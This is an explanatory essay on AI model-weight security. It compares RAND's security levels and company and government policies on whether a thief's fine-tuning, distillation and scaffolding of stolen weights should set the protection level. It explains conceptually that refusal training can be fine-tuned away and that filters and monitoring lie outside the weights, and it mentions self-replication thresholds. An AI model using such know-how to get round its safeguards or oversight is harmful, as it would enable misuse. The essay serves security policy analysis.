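# Setting Security Levels by How Cheaply a Model Can Be Improved

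## Model weights, ways to improve them, and the scale of security levels

Model weight security is the protection of a trained AI model against theft. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their most capable models over the internet but keep the models themselves on servers they control. They decide how strongly to guard each model mostly by what it can do when they test it. But a thief could train a stolen copy further or give it better tools, often for a small fraction of what the original training cost. This raises the question of whether the level of protection should depend on the capability the developer measured or the capability a thief could reach.

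### What a thief would be taking

A large language model is a long calculation that predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are pieces of words, with about four tokens to every three words. A program splits the input text into tokens, turns them into numbers, and then multiplies and adds in a fixed sequence of steps to get a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds at each step. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them, over an enormous quantity of text, to improve the predictions. Later rounds of training adjust them to make the model's answers more useful and civil. When training ends, the weights contain everything the model has learned.

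*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), is the standard reference on protecting model weights. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. RAND focused on the weights because much of the money spent making a model goes into producing them. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The only other thing the thief needs is the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation, which RAND thought it might be possible to infer from the weights.

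A company can lock up a model's weights in one place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up for RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model, which is held in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads and can leak through ordinary conversation. This know-how is much of what a thief needs to improve a stolen model, and it is the part that developers have the most trouble keeping secret.

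A developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, which makes them awkward to smuggle out, but a thief who succeeds can copy them, pass them on, and run them on machines the developer doesn't know about. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. A lapse in safeguards is easier to fix when the model is still on the company's servers. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), but a company can switch such filters back on. Improvement methods invented after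 a theft will probably also work on the stolen weights.

Refusals do not restrain a thief for long either. A commercial model will normally decline to help with a nerve agent because of several separate mechanisms. Anthropic lists classifiers (programs that check for prohibited uses and can block them), access controls, offline monitoring, and safety training of the model. Only the safety training is in the weights. The others run on the company's systems, so someone who steals the weights does not get them. Much can depend on these protections outside the weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights and differ in the filters around them, as a security commentator points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

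Safety training is more of the same kind of training. The developer pairs dangerous requests with refusals and adjusts the weights until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. Because the refusals depend only on the weights, anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away by pairing the same kind of request with helpful answers. RAND judged that abusing a stolen model without restrictions or monitoring is "eminently feasible".

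### Four ways to improve a finished model

Developers and their customers routinely improve finished models, mostly for ordinary reasons. A post-training enhancement is anything that makes a model better after its main training run, and four kinds matter most for a stolen model.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data or tasks. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on ten thousand of its own discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the hospital's style, with the right abbreviations. The training changes the weights slightly, and the new behaviour is saved in the weights file. This is cheap because the model already learned grammar and most of the necessary medicine in the main training run, so the hospital pays only for the fine-tuning.

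In distillation, one model trains on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. For example, an online shop can have an expensive model answer a hundred thousand typical customer questions, then train a small, cheap model to give the same answers. Attackers can train a stolen model on the answers of a newer one that they rent as ordinary customers. They can also train their own model on the target's answers without stealing its weights, which is why RAND included distillation in its list of 38 ways to attack a developer's weights.

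Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in many steps. For example, a model alone can only suggest a fix for a bug, but a coding assistant that adds scaffolding to the same weights can open the files, run the tests, read the error message and try again until the tests pass.

Using more computing at run time also leaves the weights unchanged. The user can let the model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or give it the same maths problem thirty times and keep the most common answer. The user pays for this extra computing with every question, whereas the hospital pays for its fine-tuning run once.

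These methods can be combined. A thief can fine-tune a stolen model to work well with a particular scaffold and then let it run for longer. Paying customers can do some of this too, since scaffolds and longer run times work over an ordinary connection, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. But the company filters and monitors what customers do, while a thief can work unobserved and change the weights without the company's restrictions.

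In elicitation, testers try to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training, which are the same methods a thief could use. A test with a good scaffold already includes part of what a thief would add, so an estimate of what the model can do "as it stands" depends a good deal on how hard the testers tried.

### RAND's five attackers and five levels

RAND sorted operations against a developer into five classes by the people, time, money and existing infrastructure behind them. It then defined a security level meant to withstand each class, from SL1 for class 1 to SL5 for class 5. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the five classes as a way to describe who might misuse a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes RAND's definition of class 2 in full, and *Toward Quantitative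 Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds nine models of cybercrime on the definitions of classes 1 to 3. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues give the fullest recent description of class 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Class 1: amateurs | Limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; encryption of the weights on a best-effort basis |
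| SL2 | Class 2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person broadly capable in information security, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Class 3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme |
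| SL4 | Class 4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Between classes 3 and 5; the top states can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; processors that protect the weights during use |
| SL5 | Class 5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | About 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

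Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asked for independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that a single failure does not expose the weights. It grouped insiders with crime syndicates because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

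The dollar figures are budgets for the theft and exclude whatever the attacker spends on the model afterwards. The two amounts need not be related. A disgruntled employee might copy the weights for almost nothing and then have no computers to run them on, while a state that spent millions on the break-in could spend far more on improving the model. The figures also don't capture everything a state brings to the theft itself. RAND warned that intelligence agencies reuse their tools, so one more operation costs them far less than developing the capability from scratch.

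RAND defined SL2 as a system that can "likely thwart" most class 2 attempts, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that nobody has attached a probability to "likely". The probability matters because attackers try more than once, so a level that seems adequate against one group can be poor protection against all the groups of that size. If a single operation has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

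The experts RAND consulted agreed closely on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and argued over details at SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a class 5 operation. The scale is therefore reasonably reliable at the lower levels but closer to informed guesswork at the upper ones.

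### The attempt to specify SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues have started to describe what SL5 would involve in a draft (version 0.1, March 2026) from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025 and lists security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic among its contributors. The task force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on work that can't be done quickly, such as constructing buildings, influencing chip designs and vetting staff.

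The design puts training, development and internal use of the most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside. The network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where machines handle the weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that has been tested and digitally signed. A physical cap on bandwidth at its boundary is meant to keep the weights in even if every other defence fails. The cap relies on the size of the file, since two terabytes would take about 23 days to get out at one megabyte per second. RAND's experts had argued heatedly over limits of this kind, which some considered incredibly useful and others considered both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. The draft accepts that transfers above the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, and that training one model across several sites may therefore be infeasible.

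Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in a developer's outside data. They doubt that long-distance links can be secured against a state, even with several encryptors in series. Current AI chips are also inadequate because their makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* makes a narrower proposal for sites that only run finished models, which RAND considers buildable today with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general commercial service.

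### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who placed both companies at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the US National Security Council and has since examined security at the two companies, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters carried the story but said it could not verify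 it independently.

Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. This objection has some force against the exact rating, because much of what separates SL2 from SL3 (the software through which staff reach the weights, the insider-threat programme) is hard to see from outside. It is weaker against the broader finding, because Anthropic had described much the same limits itself. Faisal writes that in its risk report of 14 August 2026, the company described its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 as not good enough. It said its current safeguards did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days (software flaws the vendor does not yet know about). It added that no frontier developer meets that bar.

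RAND's SL3 covers insiders but not state operations. A company that excludes states and the more sophisticated insiders is aiming at roughly SL3 or slightly below it, which fits what the *Financial Times* heard. (Anthropic's "ASL-3" belongs to a different scale, which covers misuse by customers as well as theft. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains.) The public evidence about OpenAI is thinner and comes mainly from the newspaper's sources.

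Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that AI companies could do much more to protect their models and should have to, given what they say about the risks. Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) raised the concern that stronger security may cost the companies a lot. Both points seem right. RAND expected SL4 to require far larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and a developer that imposed SL5 on every model would struggle to sell any of them, so companies have to choose which models get which level.

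### The two rules

RAND's scale relates security measures to the attackers they can probably stop. RAND said explicitly that the levels do not by themselves determine how much security a model needs. The SL5 draft likewise leaves each company to designate the models that require SL5. Companies' policies base that decision on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection.

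The two rules can assign different security levels to the same model. Suppose a company holds a model at SL4 if it can guide a novice through a specific dangerous laboratory procedure at least half the time, and at SL3 otherwise. Its new model succeeds 35 percent of the time in testing, but a thief with $50,000 and two months could fine-tune a stolen copy to succeed 60 percent of the time.

The current-capability rule sets the security level by what the model can currently do in tests. Under this rule, the company looks at the 35 percent and keeps the model at SL3.

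The improved-capability rule sets the security level by what a thief could make the model do within a stated improvement budget. This budget covers the money, computing, data, skill and time that the company assumes a given thief will put into the stolen model. If the budget is $50,000 and two months, the company uses the 60 percent figure and must protect the model at SL4 from the start, even though no version on its own servers has crossed the threshold yet.

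## How company policies and laws count later improvement

Anthropic included a version of the improved-capability rule in its first public safety policy in September 2023 and has reworded it several times since. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the European Union and California have published rules that touch on the same problem. The rules differ on which of a thief's improvements count towards the security level, and on how much effort a developer must assume the thief will make. Each wording can be tested on the hypothetical model from the previous section, which scores 35 percent in tests and 60 percent after $50,000 of fine-tuning, with SL4 required from 50 percent.

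### Anthropic's 1 percent rule

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own security requirements. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model belonged to ASL-3 if it had either of two dangerous capabilities, immediately or after post-training work costing "less than 1% of the total training cost". The first was substantially increasing the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. The second was showing early signs of replicating itself without human help, defined as a 50 percent success rate on a listed set of tasks. ASL-3 security had to make theft unlikely by non-state attackers and expensive for states.

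The 1 percent could cover fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools, prompting or anything else, using the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time. RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, which would make the allowance $780,000. The $50,000 of fine-tuning in the example fits within the allowance for any model that cost more than $5 million to train, so the developer would have to give the example model the stronger protection.

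The 1 percent clause made safety training, however good, irrelevant to the security level. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse so reliably that it never gives dangerous help in ordinary tests. A careless version of the current-capability rule would class that model as harmless. Under the 1 percent clause, the developer has to consider what the model would do after a thief had spent the allowance on modifying it, and Anthropic thought a thief could "almost certainly" remove the refusals for less than that.

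Anthropic's second reason doesn't depend on the cost of removing refusals. The ASL-3 standard applied to a model that was dangerous at any stage of its training. Between the main training run and the safety training, a developer's servers hold a version that hasn't yet been trained to refuse, and a thief might steal that version. Anthropic concluded that ASL-3 should describe the model's "underlying knowledge and abilities".

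Safety training still mattered for release. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, the company had to let outside experts attack it with the safety training and misuse detection switched on, and could release it only if the experts failed to get seriously dangerous help. The same model could therefore get one result without its safeguards, used to decide how to store it, and another with them, used to decide whether to sell access. This seems right, since the safeguards restrict customers but not someone who steals the model.

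Anthropic also promised to test with techniques close to its best, so that it would not underestimate what someone could get out of a stolen copy. It would repeat the tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted upwards for better methods) rose fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to trigger stronger security early, with a sixfold margin in effective compute. It also agreed to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to staff who needed it, which would deny a thief some of the know-how for improving the weights.

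The weakness of the 1 percent clause was that it counted only techniques known when the company ran its tests. Retesting every three months lets a developer better protect the copy on its own servers when a better fine-tuning method appears, but does nothing about a copy that has already been stolen. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem. It described a small risk that a stolen ASL-3 model could survive and spread on its own after later advances in post-training, and said that the size of such advances was hard to estimate.

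### Why Anthropic dropped the figure

In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy replaced the 1 percent figure and the sixfold margin with two looser requirements. Testers had to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and informally estimate how further scaling and research would raise the model's results. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that new research can make specific methods outdated, and that the science of evaluation is too immature to support a precise margin.

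Experience under the first policy was part of the reason. The version history on Anthropic's website lists where the company fell short of its own rules in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, its tests were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin, because no available technique could predict it with confidence, so the company relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One round of testing finished three days late, and Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six so that its teams would not rush. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

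These reasons justify dropping the sixfold margin better than they justify dropping the 1 percent figure. Setting a margin requires a forecast, which Anthropic had found it couldn't make. A company can apply a spending limit without one, by spending the money on improving its model and measuring the result. New research doesn't necessarily make such a limit obsolete either. If fine-tuning becomes cheaper, 1 percent buys more improvement and the rule becomes stricter, as it should. The better argument against the figure is that some new and powerful form of post-training might cost more than 1 percent and still be affordable to a serious thief.

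In 2023 the figure was part of the definition of a dangerous model. When Anthropic removed it, the change log described it as an example of testing methodology, the share of computing to spend on elicitation. The same revision stopped using "ASL" for models and kept it for sets of safeguards, so the old definition no longer had a place in the policy. After that, the company's testers had to judge how much improvement to count.

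In version 2.0, Anthropic also withdrew its promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation by outsiders. It reasoned that models stored at ASL-2 had not reached harmful capability thresholds, but said distillation remained a concern for more capable models. The promise did not cover thieves who use distillation to improve stolen weights. Anthropic's 2023 list of post-training techniques does not name distillation, but it would have counted because it is a form of fine-tuning.

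### "Absent surprising advances"

In version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". (The phrase is older than version 2.2, which changed only the treatment of insiders, as Anthropic notes in its version history.)

Because the phrase excludes only surprising advances, the company has to allow for expected ones. "Widely accessible" means available to a moderately resourced group, without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. In a footnote, Anthropic added headroom for two cases: a customer modifying the model through the company's own fine-tuning products, and a thief taking it "in the months following testing" and using it to build something that crosses a threshold. The newer wording is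 closer to the improved-capability rule than the 2023 wording in one respect, since it covers improvements nobody has made yet. But it describes the attacker instead of setting a sum of money, and "the months following" could mean three months or twelve.

Testers therefore had to assume that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and weight theft were both possible, and to test versions of the model without its safety training. They had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. This is a low minimum because it teaches the model nothing about pathogens, whereas a thief planning a biological attack would presumably train it on biology.

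Testers also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next full round of testing. Anthropic acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate. It scheduled a new round after six months of accumulated improvements, using calendar time because it had no way to measure how much the improvements added.

The most useful feature of version 2.2 may be that it required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless the company could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 on this basis, before establishing that the model had the capability in question. If the stronger protection wasn't ready, the company had to find interim measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and as a last resort delete the weights. The drawback is that a model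 that isn't dangerous may stay under expensive protection for a long time, and Anthropic said it expected that this could happen.

Under the 2025 wording, the example model would probably get the stronger protection. A group with $50,000 and two months seems moderately resourced, so the answer depends only on whether the fine-tuning method is public. This condition leaves a gap because improvements that rely on confidential information don't count as widely accessible, even though a thief is unusually likely to have such information. An employee who copies the weights may also know the company's unpublished training methods, and an outsider who breaks in may steal documents along with the weights.

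Anthropic also limited which attackers ASL-3 security had to stop. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, because it expected further testing to show that the model would add little to a state's ability to do harm. It also excluded sophisticated insiders, partly because it expected large-scale dangerous access to come from jailbreaks rather than theft.

### A strong argument, without a unilateral promise

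Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists it as current (Anthropic, 2026). For each capability threshold, version 3.4 gives Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. It no longer lists required controls for future models. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that the risk is low.

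The scope of the argument depends on the threshold. For models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends arguing that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this will probably require precautions against opportunistic theft, and it expects to meet this standard itself.

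A model crosses the next threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. For this threshold, the argument has to cover well-staffed attackers and harm done with "stolen or modified model weights". Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers not restrained by a credible governance regime. It recommends the same security for models that can automate AI research, and adds that even malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, should not be able to cause a catastrophe by using or altering the model.

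Anthropic does not promise to do this on its own because, it says, the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped to improve its security while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. For the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of use, and policy recommendations for governments. For automated research, its plans include ambitious security research projects.

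*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In version 3.4, the comparable commitments are conditional and apply to models that can automate AI research. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments that it cannot yet match. It also says it remains free to pause in other cases. Security reviews recently put Anthropic at or just below SL3, so its practice falls short of its recommendation.

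The 2026 wording is the broadest of the three ways of counting improvement, and also the vaguest. An argument that theft won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely has to cover everything a thief might do with the weights, including fine-tuning, scaffolding, distillation and methods not yet invented. But Anthropic states no improvement budget or period, so one analyst could assume a thief with $50,000 and another a thief with $5 million, and both could claim to have followed the policy. The closest Anthropic comes to a figure is a footnote describing a well-resourced team as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. That budget is for a weapons project, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of it would go on improving the model.

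### OpenAI's tests and the Astra decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs the framework's listed security controls, which include layered defences, strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and outside audits. For self-improvement, High requires no other safeguards. The framework does not specify which class of attacker these controls should stop, and it does not use RAND's levels. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified controls good enough for that level.

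OpenAI's tests include much of what a thief would add to a stolen model. To approximate what the adversary in its threat model could get from the model, its testers use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version that almost never refuses. But OpenAI adjusts the tests to the access it expects attackers to have, and its example is fine-tuning "if the weights will be released". Testers therefore need not fine-tune beyond removing refusals when OpenAI does not plan to release the weights.

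This seems inconsistent with the purpose of the security controls. Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them in the same ways as someone who downloads an open-weight model. If theft is likely enough to justify the controls, it seems likely enough to justify the fine-tuning test that decides whether they apply. In the example, OpenAI's testers could stop at 35 percent and leave the model at the lower level.

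In defence of OpenAI's approach, its decisions rest on judgement as well as scores. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, watches for new techniques, and reassesses when needed. Its safety advisers can therefore take a thief's fine-tuning into account, but they don't have to. However, when OpenAI itself fine-tunes or distils a model that was below High, it ordinarily requires no further safety measures unless it has reason to think the capability has risen significantly. That default is sensible for a company adapting its own products, but it doesn't suit the case of a thief who is deliberately trying to raise a dangerous capability.

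On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model called Astra. Internal tests had shown large advances in coding and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI said it was strengthening the protection and encryption of model weights, isolating test environments, restricting access to networks and tools, and adding monitoring. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

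OpenAI made the announcement before it had reached a firm conclusion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said on 1 September that further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Because OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as enough, it had started strengthening its security more than three weeks earlier. The burden of proof in Anthropic's 2025 policy works in much the same way. The case also shows a drawback of waiting for test results. The weights already existed when the results came in, and some of the work on them did not meet the standard that OpenAI now thought they needed. A forecast of Astra's likely capability could have led OpenAI to start the security work earlier. A forecast of what a thief could add might have led it to start earlier still, but nothing in OpenAI's announcement suggests that it considered this.

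The framework may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that the company's new monitoring required about 20 percent extra computing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published the same day, attributes the company's stronger safeguards to the Astra findings and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

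OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's law and the EU Code. It takes a different approach to weights, in which encryption, monitoring, logging and approval by more than one person apply to unreleased weights in general, regardless of the model's capabilities. OpenAI uses the framework's capability tiers to assess risk and decide whether to deploy a model. The upper two tiers largely repeat the wording of High and Critical.

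Under the same document, OpenAI adds "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but the document doesn't specify their size. The example given is treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI can't rule this out. OpenAI will also update its risk report on a model covered by the EU rules if further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities, and will consider an update every six months in any case. These reviews mainly cover OpenAI's own versions of the model. They could consider a new fine-tuning method that a thief might use, but the document doesn't require this.

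### Google DeepMind's use of RAND's levels

Google DeepMind ties security to RAND's scale more directly than the other two companies. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and recommends a RAND level for each: SL2 for models that give significant help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. Like Anthropic in 2023, Google says it protects weights because a thief can remove the safeguards.

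Anyone can look up what SL2 and SL4 are meant to withstand, so a commitment to them is easier to check than a promise of a strong argument. The levels are modest for weapons. SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, set for a similar threshold, is meant to stop organised crime and terrorist groups.

Google allows for later improvement mainly through its tests. It runs early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds set so that a warning should come before the model reaches the critical level. It tries to give the model suitable scaffolding and other additions, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. In the May 2024 first version of its framework, Google aimed to test again after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The example model, at 35 percent, would trigger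 a well-placed alert. But Google doesn't give a budget for a thief's fine-tuning, so the result depends on how far below 50 percent the company sets the alert.

### The EU Code and California's SB 53

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both start from the amount of computing used in training, because laws have to start from something a regulator can check. The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for those developers to show that they comply. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

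Under the EU Code, every covered model needs adequate protection against theft. The developer sets a security goal naming the attackers it intends to stop, and has to consider its models' current and expected capabilities. Testers have to draw out as much capability as relevant misusers could, using methods that include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and more computing at run time. When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to leave a margin for capability gains after the assessment, among other things.

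Together, these provisions contain most of the elements of an improved-capability rule. If a developer accepts theft as a risk scenario, it should give the example model the stronger protection, because a misuser could clearly manage $50,000 of fine-tuning after stealing it. But the developer still chooses which attacker to consider and how large a margin to use, so two signatories could reach different conclusions about the same model.

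The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing something worse than the free alternative. Anthropic was stricter in 2023, when it said the danger posed by other companies' language models should not lower the level required for its own. OpenAI's policy falls in between. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk and that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's.

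SB 53 leaves much more to the company and prescribes no security level. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk and protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law's computing threshold includes fine-tuning, but only the developer's own. Reportable incidents include theft or modification of weights only if it leads to death or injury. A thief's possible improvements therefore affect the security level only if the developer has included them in its framework.

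### The wordings compared

The last column of the table applies each wording to the example model.

| Text | What triggers stronger security | Which later improvements count | Up to what effort | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Dangerous capability now or after cheap post-training | Fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding, prompting; known methods only | Under 1% of training cost | Stronger protection |
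| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Failure to show that the model will stay below a threshold | The same, plus expected advances in the months after testing | What a moderately resourced group could do without confidential information | Stronger protection if the method is public |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Capability thresholds, with a strong argument about theft | Anything done with stolen or modified weights | No figure; depends on the attackers considered | Probably stronger, with no unilateral promise at the highest thresholds |
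| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | High or Critical capability | Best available scaffolds; fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | What the adversary in the threat model could do | Could stay at the lower level |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | None; covers unreleased weights generally | Uncertainty about scaffolding and elicitation, through a margin | No figure | Same protection either way |
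| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Critical capability levels, each with a RAND level | Scaffolding and other additions; later gains through alert thresholds | No figure | Depends on where the alert is set |
| EU Code (2025) | Systemic-risk status; the developer then sets a security goal | Fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding, run-time computing; later gains through a margin | What relevant misusers could do | Stronger protection if the developer counts theft as a scenario |
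| SB 53 (2025) | Training computing and revenue | Whatever the developer's framework includes | Set by the developer | Depends on the developer's framework |

None of these texts has a separate category for distillation by a thief, although their broader categories cover it as a kind of fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2023 policy is the only one that gives a figure for the thief's spending, and its 2025 policy is the only one that expressly accounts for theft in the months after a test. A rule could combine the two by requiring the higher security level for any model that a group could bring to the threshold from a stolen copy, given a stated sum, a stated number of months and the methods likely to be available by then. The developer would also have to use the higher level whenever it couldn't show that such a group would fall short, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI began to do with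 Astra.

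## Deciding whose improvements to count, and up to what cost

A developer that adopts the improved-capability rule has to assume how much a thief would spend improving a stolen model, and the required security level can change with that assumption. An amateur might spend $1,000, while a state might spend $1 billion. A developer can choose between such figures more easily if it knows why later improvements should count.

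### The argument for counting later improvement

A developer can't recall or restrict a stolen copy of a model, so it has to consider what the copy could do for as long as anyone wants to use it. A test result only shows what the copy can do at first. This reasoning assumes that the copy stays worth having. If a better model were free to download a week later, it would hardly matter that the theft was permanent.

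A developer divides its post-training among coding, writing, mathematics, refusals and much else. A thief can also put the whole budget into one dangerous task, and won't mind if the model gets worse at everything else. This assumes that the thief can get data or feedback that teaches the task, which is more plausible for hacking than for biology. A thief can generate thousands of hacking problems and score them automatically, because a program can check within seconds whether an attack on a test server worked, whereas testing a laboratory procedure requires a laboratory and often takes weeks.

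Improving a model costs much less than training it. This matters only if a small amount of further training raises the dangerous ability enough to cross a threshold, and if the thief can afford that training. Only experiments can show whether the first condition holds. The second depends on the thief's budget, since half a million dollars is 0.5 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, but most amateurs don't have it.

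Security, however, is slow to build. RAND warned that parts of SL5 may take years, and advised organisations that need to climb several levels quickly to start on the slow measures before finishing the basic ones. Models change faster. Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below its weapons threshold for ordinary protection, but three months later could not make the same judgment about Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 was a new model rather than an improved copy of the old one, but the case shows how little warning a developer may get.

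Security takes a long time to upgrade, which is a reason to start early under either rule, since a developer using the current-capability rule could also forecast its next test result. The rules differ in whether they account for improvements a thief could make to a stolen copy. Even a company that could move from SL3 to SL4 overnight would be too late if someone had stolen the weights the week before. The case for the improved-capability rule therefore rests mainly on the fact that theft can't be undone and on how much dangerous ability a thief can afford to add.

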